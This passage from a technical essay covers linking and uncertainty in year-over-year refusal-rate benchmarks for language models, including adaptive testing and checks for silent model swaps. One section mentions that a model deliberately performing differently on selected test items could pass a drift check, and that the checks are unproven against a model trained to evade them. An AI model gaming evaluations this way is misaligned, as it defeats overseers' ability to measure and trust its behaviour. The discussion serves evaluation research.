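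The OECD, which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, likewise requires enough common items, stable measurement properties, and coverage of each part of the subject. In 2015 it moved PISA mainly to computers, changed the scaling model, and stopped counting unanswered items at the end of a test as wrong. It left the old results as they were and includes the uncertainty from these changes when it tests whether a trend is significant. Evaluators of language models can usually rescore old responses, but they may still need the OECD's approach when test conditions change.

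### How linking error builds up

Each link between two sets has some error, and a chain of links accumulates it. If the errors are independent and each link has a standard error of s, a chain of k links has a standard error of

SE = s · √k.

With s = 0.1 logits, nine yearly links give an accumulated linking error of 0.1 × √9 = 0.3 logits. For a refusal rate near 50%, that error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±14 percentage points, so after ten years of testing the evaluator could be unable to tell whether models had become stricter.

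The alternative is to link every new set directly to the first. The table compares the standard errors of the two plans, again assuming 0.1 for each link.

| Comparison | Chain of yearly links | Direct links to year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 8 with year 9 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Year 4 with year 9 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Year 0 with year 9 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Direct links are worse for comparing neighbouring years, because the comparison goes through year 0 and so uses two links instead of one. They are better when the chain would need more than two links. An evaluator can maintain both, using the bridging runs for consecutive versions and the direct links for long trends.

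The square root applies only if the errors are independent. If the anchors leak a little more each year and every link overstates the rise in strictness by 0.05, nine links overstate it by 0.45. More prompts or more models would not reduce this error.

Exam boards have seen such drift. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, used data from 44 administrations of the SAT. When they linked each new test to a single old one, the tables for converting raw scores to reported scores moved further from the official tables with each link. They describe this as a random walk, in which each new error adds to the earlier ones. Puhan (2007), in *Scale Drift in Equating on a Test That Employs Cut Scores*, warns that the accumulated error can make scores from different periods incomparable.

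In *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating*, Wiberg compared a direct link with chains of two and three links between four administrations of the Swedish university admissions test. The plans gave similar results on the real data because the score distributions were very similar. Wiberg then simulated 39 scenarios, some varying the test-takers' ability or the tests' difficulty. The error was always smallest with the direct link and largest with the longest chain.

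Wiberg also restates four rules from the psychometricians Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan. Two are to keep the number of links small, both between successive tests and between each test and the first. Another is to link tests given at the same time of year, since spring and autumn candidates may differ. For language models, the nearest equivalent is probably to link through models similar to the ones being compared.

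The last rule is to avoid linking back to the same test too often. An evaluator should therefore limit their reliance on the year 0 set, because any flaw in it would affect every later result. Liu, Guo and Dorans (2014), in *A Comparison of Raw-to-Scale Conversion Consistency Between Single- and Multiple-Linking*, recommend using several links whenever possible. According to Wiberg, they found the most drift when they linked each test to one old form, and more stable results when they linked it to two or three.

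A second route also provides a check. Suppose the direct link gives a rise in strictness of 0.5 for a version, with a standard error of 0.1, and the nine-link chain gives 1.1, with a standard error of 0.3. If the routes are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32. The gap of 0.6 is almost two standard errors, so the evaluator should look for a faulty link before averaging the estimates.

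### Keeping a reference model, and replacing it

Evaluators can link a later year's results directly to year 0 by using some of the same prompts or testing some of the same models in both years. Early models with downloadable weights are often the safer link, provided that the evaluator keeps a copy of both the weights and the software that runs them. A small group of models is better than one, because a single model may respond oddly to a new kind of request.

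Even a model that can still be run will eventually become a poor reference. If current versions are much stricter than the reference models, the reference models will refuse almost none of the prompts that best distinguish the current versions. Their responses will then give little information about where those prompts belong on the scale.

The evaluator should therefore choose new reference models while the old ones are still useful, and have both groups answer the same prompts. Using prompts from several years' sets makes this handover more precise than an ordinary yearly link. If the handover has a standard error of 0.05 and the yearly link has one of 0.1, a comparison with year 0 after one handover has a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.11. The series then gains an extra link every few years instead of every year.

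If a provider withdraws a hosted reference model without warning, an evaluator who has the old prompts and responses can still do the handover. The successors can answer the old prompts, and one judge can score both sets of responses. This is weaker than a planned handover, because the successors may have seen those prompts in training and nobody can check whether the test conditions have changed.

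### Adaptive tests

In an adaptive test, each version receives different prompts by design. A computer starts with a prompt whose location is mid-range. After each response, it updates its estimate of θ and chooses the prompt that provides the most information at that estimate. A version that refuses the first prompt next gets one that only stricter versions would refuse, while a version that answers it gets one that even lax versions usually refuse.

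*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to tests of knowledge and reasoning. It also showed how to stop a test early, once the standard error of θ is smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Reaching that precision took about 20 questions at the start of one model's training and more than 80 midway through. Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions, an average of 0.01 per 100 compared with 0.75 for random selection, because faulty questions tend to have low discrimination.

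Spagliardi and colleagues tried the method on six safety benchmarks. For each, they calibrated the items on some of the models and checked how well a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten other models. The table shows the shortest adaptive test whose ranking correlated at 0.90 or more with the full ranking, and the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen items.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
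|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 at 3,000 | 0.97 at 3,000 |

Wherever the adaptive test reached 0.90, it skipped between 80% and 99.9% of the items. On HarmBench, however, randomly chosen items did just as well, and on SafetyBench about 556 random items were enough to reach 0.90, while the adaptive test never reached it.

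Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar pattern. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, at 1% to 3% of the cost of the full benchmark. With 25 items, the advantage fell to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random items did at least as well on five of the study's eight benchmarks. An evaluator who can run a few hundred prompts therefore has little to gain from choosing them adaptively.

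Ranking ten different models is also much easier than detecting a change between two successive versions. Six prompts with a discrimination of 2, all located exactly at a version's θ, give a standard error of 0.41. Two versions would have to differ by more than about 1.1 logits for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Near the middle of the scale, that is a change in refusal rate from 50% to 75%.

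Adaptive tests also depend heavily on accurate item locations, because one drifted prompt affects the result far more in a test of ten prompts than in a test of 500. They select the most informative prompts repeatedly, so those are exposed most often, and in the design that Hofmann and colleagues used, every model gets the same first question. Hofmann and colleagues also note that a fixed calibration assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that no calibration model got right, so it can't separate models whose ability exceeds that maximum. They recommend updating the calibration regularly, but each update requires a new link to the old scale.

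Spagliardi and colleagues recommend a fixed subset of items when comparability matters most. Their best fixed subsets saved nearly as much as the adaptive tests did. For a long series, it makes sense to use fixed prompts for the published results and adaptive tests for quick checks during development.

### Checking for a change behind the same name

The model behind an endpoint, the address to which programs send requests, can change without announcement. Someone who treats last year's endpoint as a stable reference may then attribute the effects of that change to the prompts or to the new version. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested two ways of detecting such a change from responses alone.

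The first check estimates θ again from 40 items and compares the result with the stored estimate. To create known changes, the researchers used the system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The check flagged 84% of the runs in which every prompt came with this instruction. With only 31 such runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 93%. The changes were also large, with a median of 1.69 logits, enough to raise a refusal rate from 50% to 84%, so ordinary updates may well be harder to detect.

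When the researchers made models change their behaviour on only some prompts, θ moved by just 0.24 to 0.35 logits. A model that deliberately performed differently on selected parts of a test could therefore pass this check, and the researchers used a separate statistic to look for this unevenness.

The 40-item check could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one of the eight benchmarks. But of the 41 pairs it could not distinguish, 24 were snapshots or size variants from the same developer, the kind a provider is most likely to swap.

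Stored responses can separate models with the same θ, since the 41 pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items. The researchers collected new responses from 16 endpoints on 500 items each, and matched each endpoint to the model whose stored responses agreed with it most. This method identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It did not separate two catalogue entries that probably served the same weights, since they disagreed with each other less than either disagreed with itself on a second run.

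The amount of disagreement that counts as suspicious depends on the test. When the researchers queried the same endpoints again, the median disagreement was 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA, whose judge is sensitive to small differences in wording. One endpoint's responses disagreed with those from two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items. This was far above the 2.0% disagreement found when the researchers resampled that endpoint, though not far above the 25% median. An evaluator therefore needs repeated runs of the same endpoint, on the same items and with the same judge.

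Fonseca Rivera and colleagues state that these checks show whether behaviour has stayed the same, but can't prove which weights a provider is running. A change in routing or in the software that runs the model could also trigger the checks. The researchers altered behaviour only through prompts, and have not shown that the checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

### What a published comparison should disclose

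Readers can judge a trend only if they know how its earliest and latest results are linked. The table lists what an evaluator should disclose, with an invented example of each.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Item overlap | 400 of 500 prompts shared with the last release, including 100 private anchors |
| Item mix | Each topic's share of both sets, with its refusal rate |
| Judge and settings | Judge version and instructions, system prompt, temperature, reasoning mode, filters, test dates |
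| Linking method | Median shift of 94 anchors, with equal discriminations |
| Uncertainty | Strictness up 0.31 logits (95% interval 0.05 to 0.57, including linking error) |
| Excluded items | Six anchors dropped for drift; with them, the rise is 0.22 |

*Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS* notes that linking error matters only for comparisons across cycles. An evaluator who ranks several versions on this year's prompt set can leave it out, but has to include it in any claim about change from the results on last year's set.

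Some developers already publish part of this information. For a test of harmful coding requests, Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives the number of prompts (61), the number of runs for each (10), and the refusal rates of Haiku 5.5 (84.3%) and Haiku 4.5 (66.6%). These figures show a large rise but leave its precision unclear. The standard error of an unpaired comparison would be about 2.4 points if the ten runs of each prompt were independent, and about 7.6 points if each model always responded to the same prompt in the same way. Results for each prompt would let readers calculate the standard error and run a paired test.

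### Publishing results for each prompt

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should routinely publish each item with the test conditions, the responses and the scores. To show this is feasible, its authors built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Such data would let outsiders reweight a published rate, rescore the responses with a new judge, or look for drift in the prompts. Evaluators already have the responses, so most of the added work is formatting and checking them.

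Published prompts can leak into training data. The paper argues that open releases also help developers filter known test items out of that data and help outsiders investigate suspected leaks. But filtering works only if developers choose to do it, and it doesn't help a series whose anchors have already leaked. The paper also suggests safeguards that seem more useful here, including held-out items, access for verified researchers, and release after a fixed delay. In refusal tests, some stored responses contain the harmful help that the prompts asked for, so an evaluator may have to withhold those responses permanently.

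If prompts are replaced in stages, the evaluator can publish each block when it leaves the test, along with any responses that are safe to share. For the anchors and the blocks still in use, the evaluator can publish a code number, a category and each version's result for each prompt. Readers could then run a McNemar test, apply a different item mix or check whether a few prompts account for the whole change, without seeing the prompts. They could not rescore the responses or judge whether a prompt was reasonable, so someone outside the organisation should have access to the full set.
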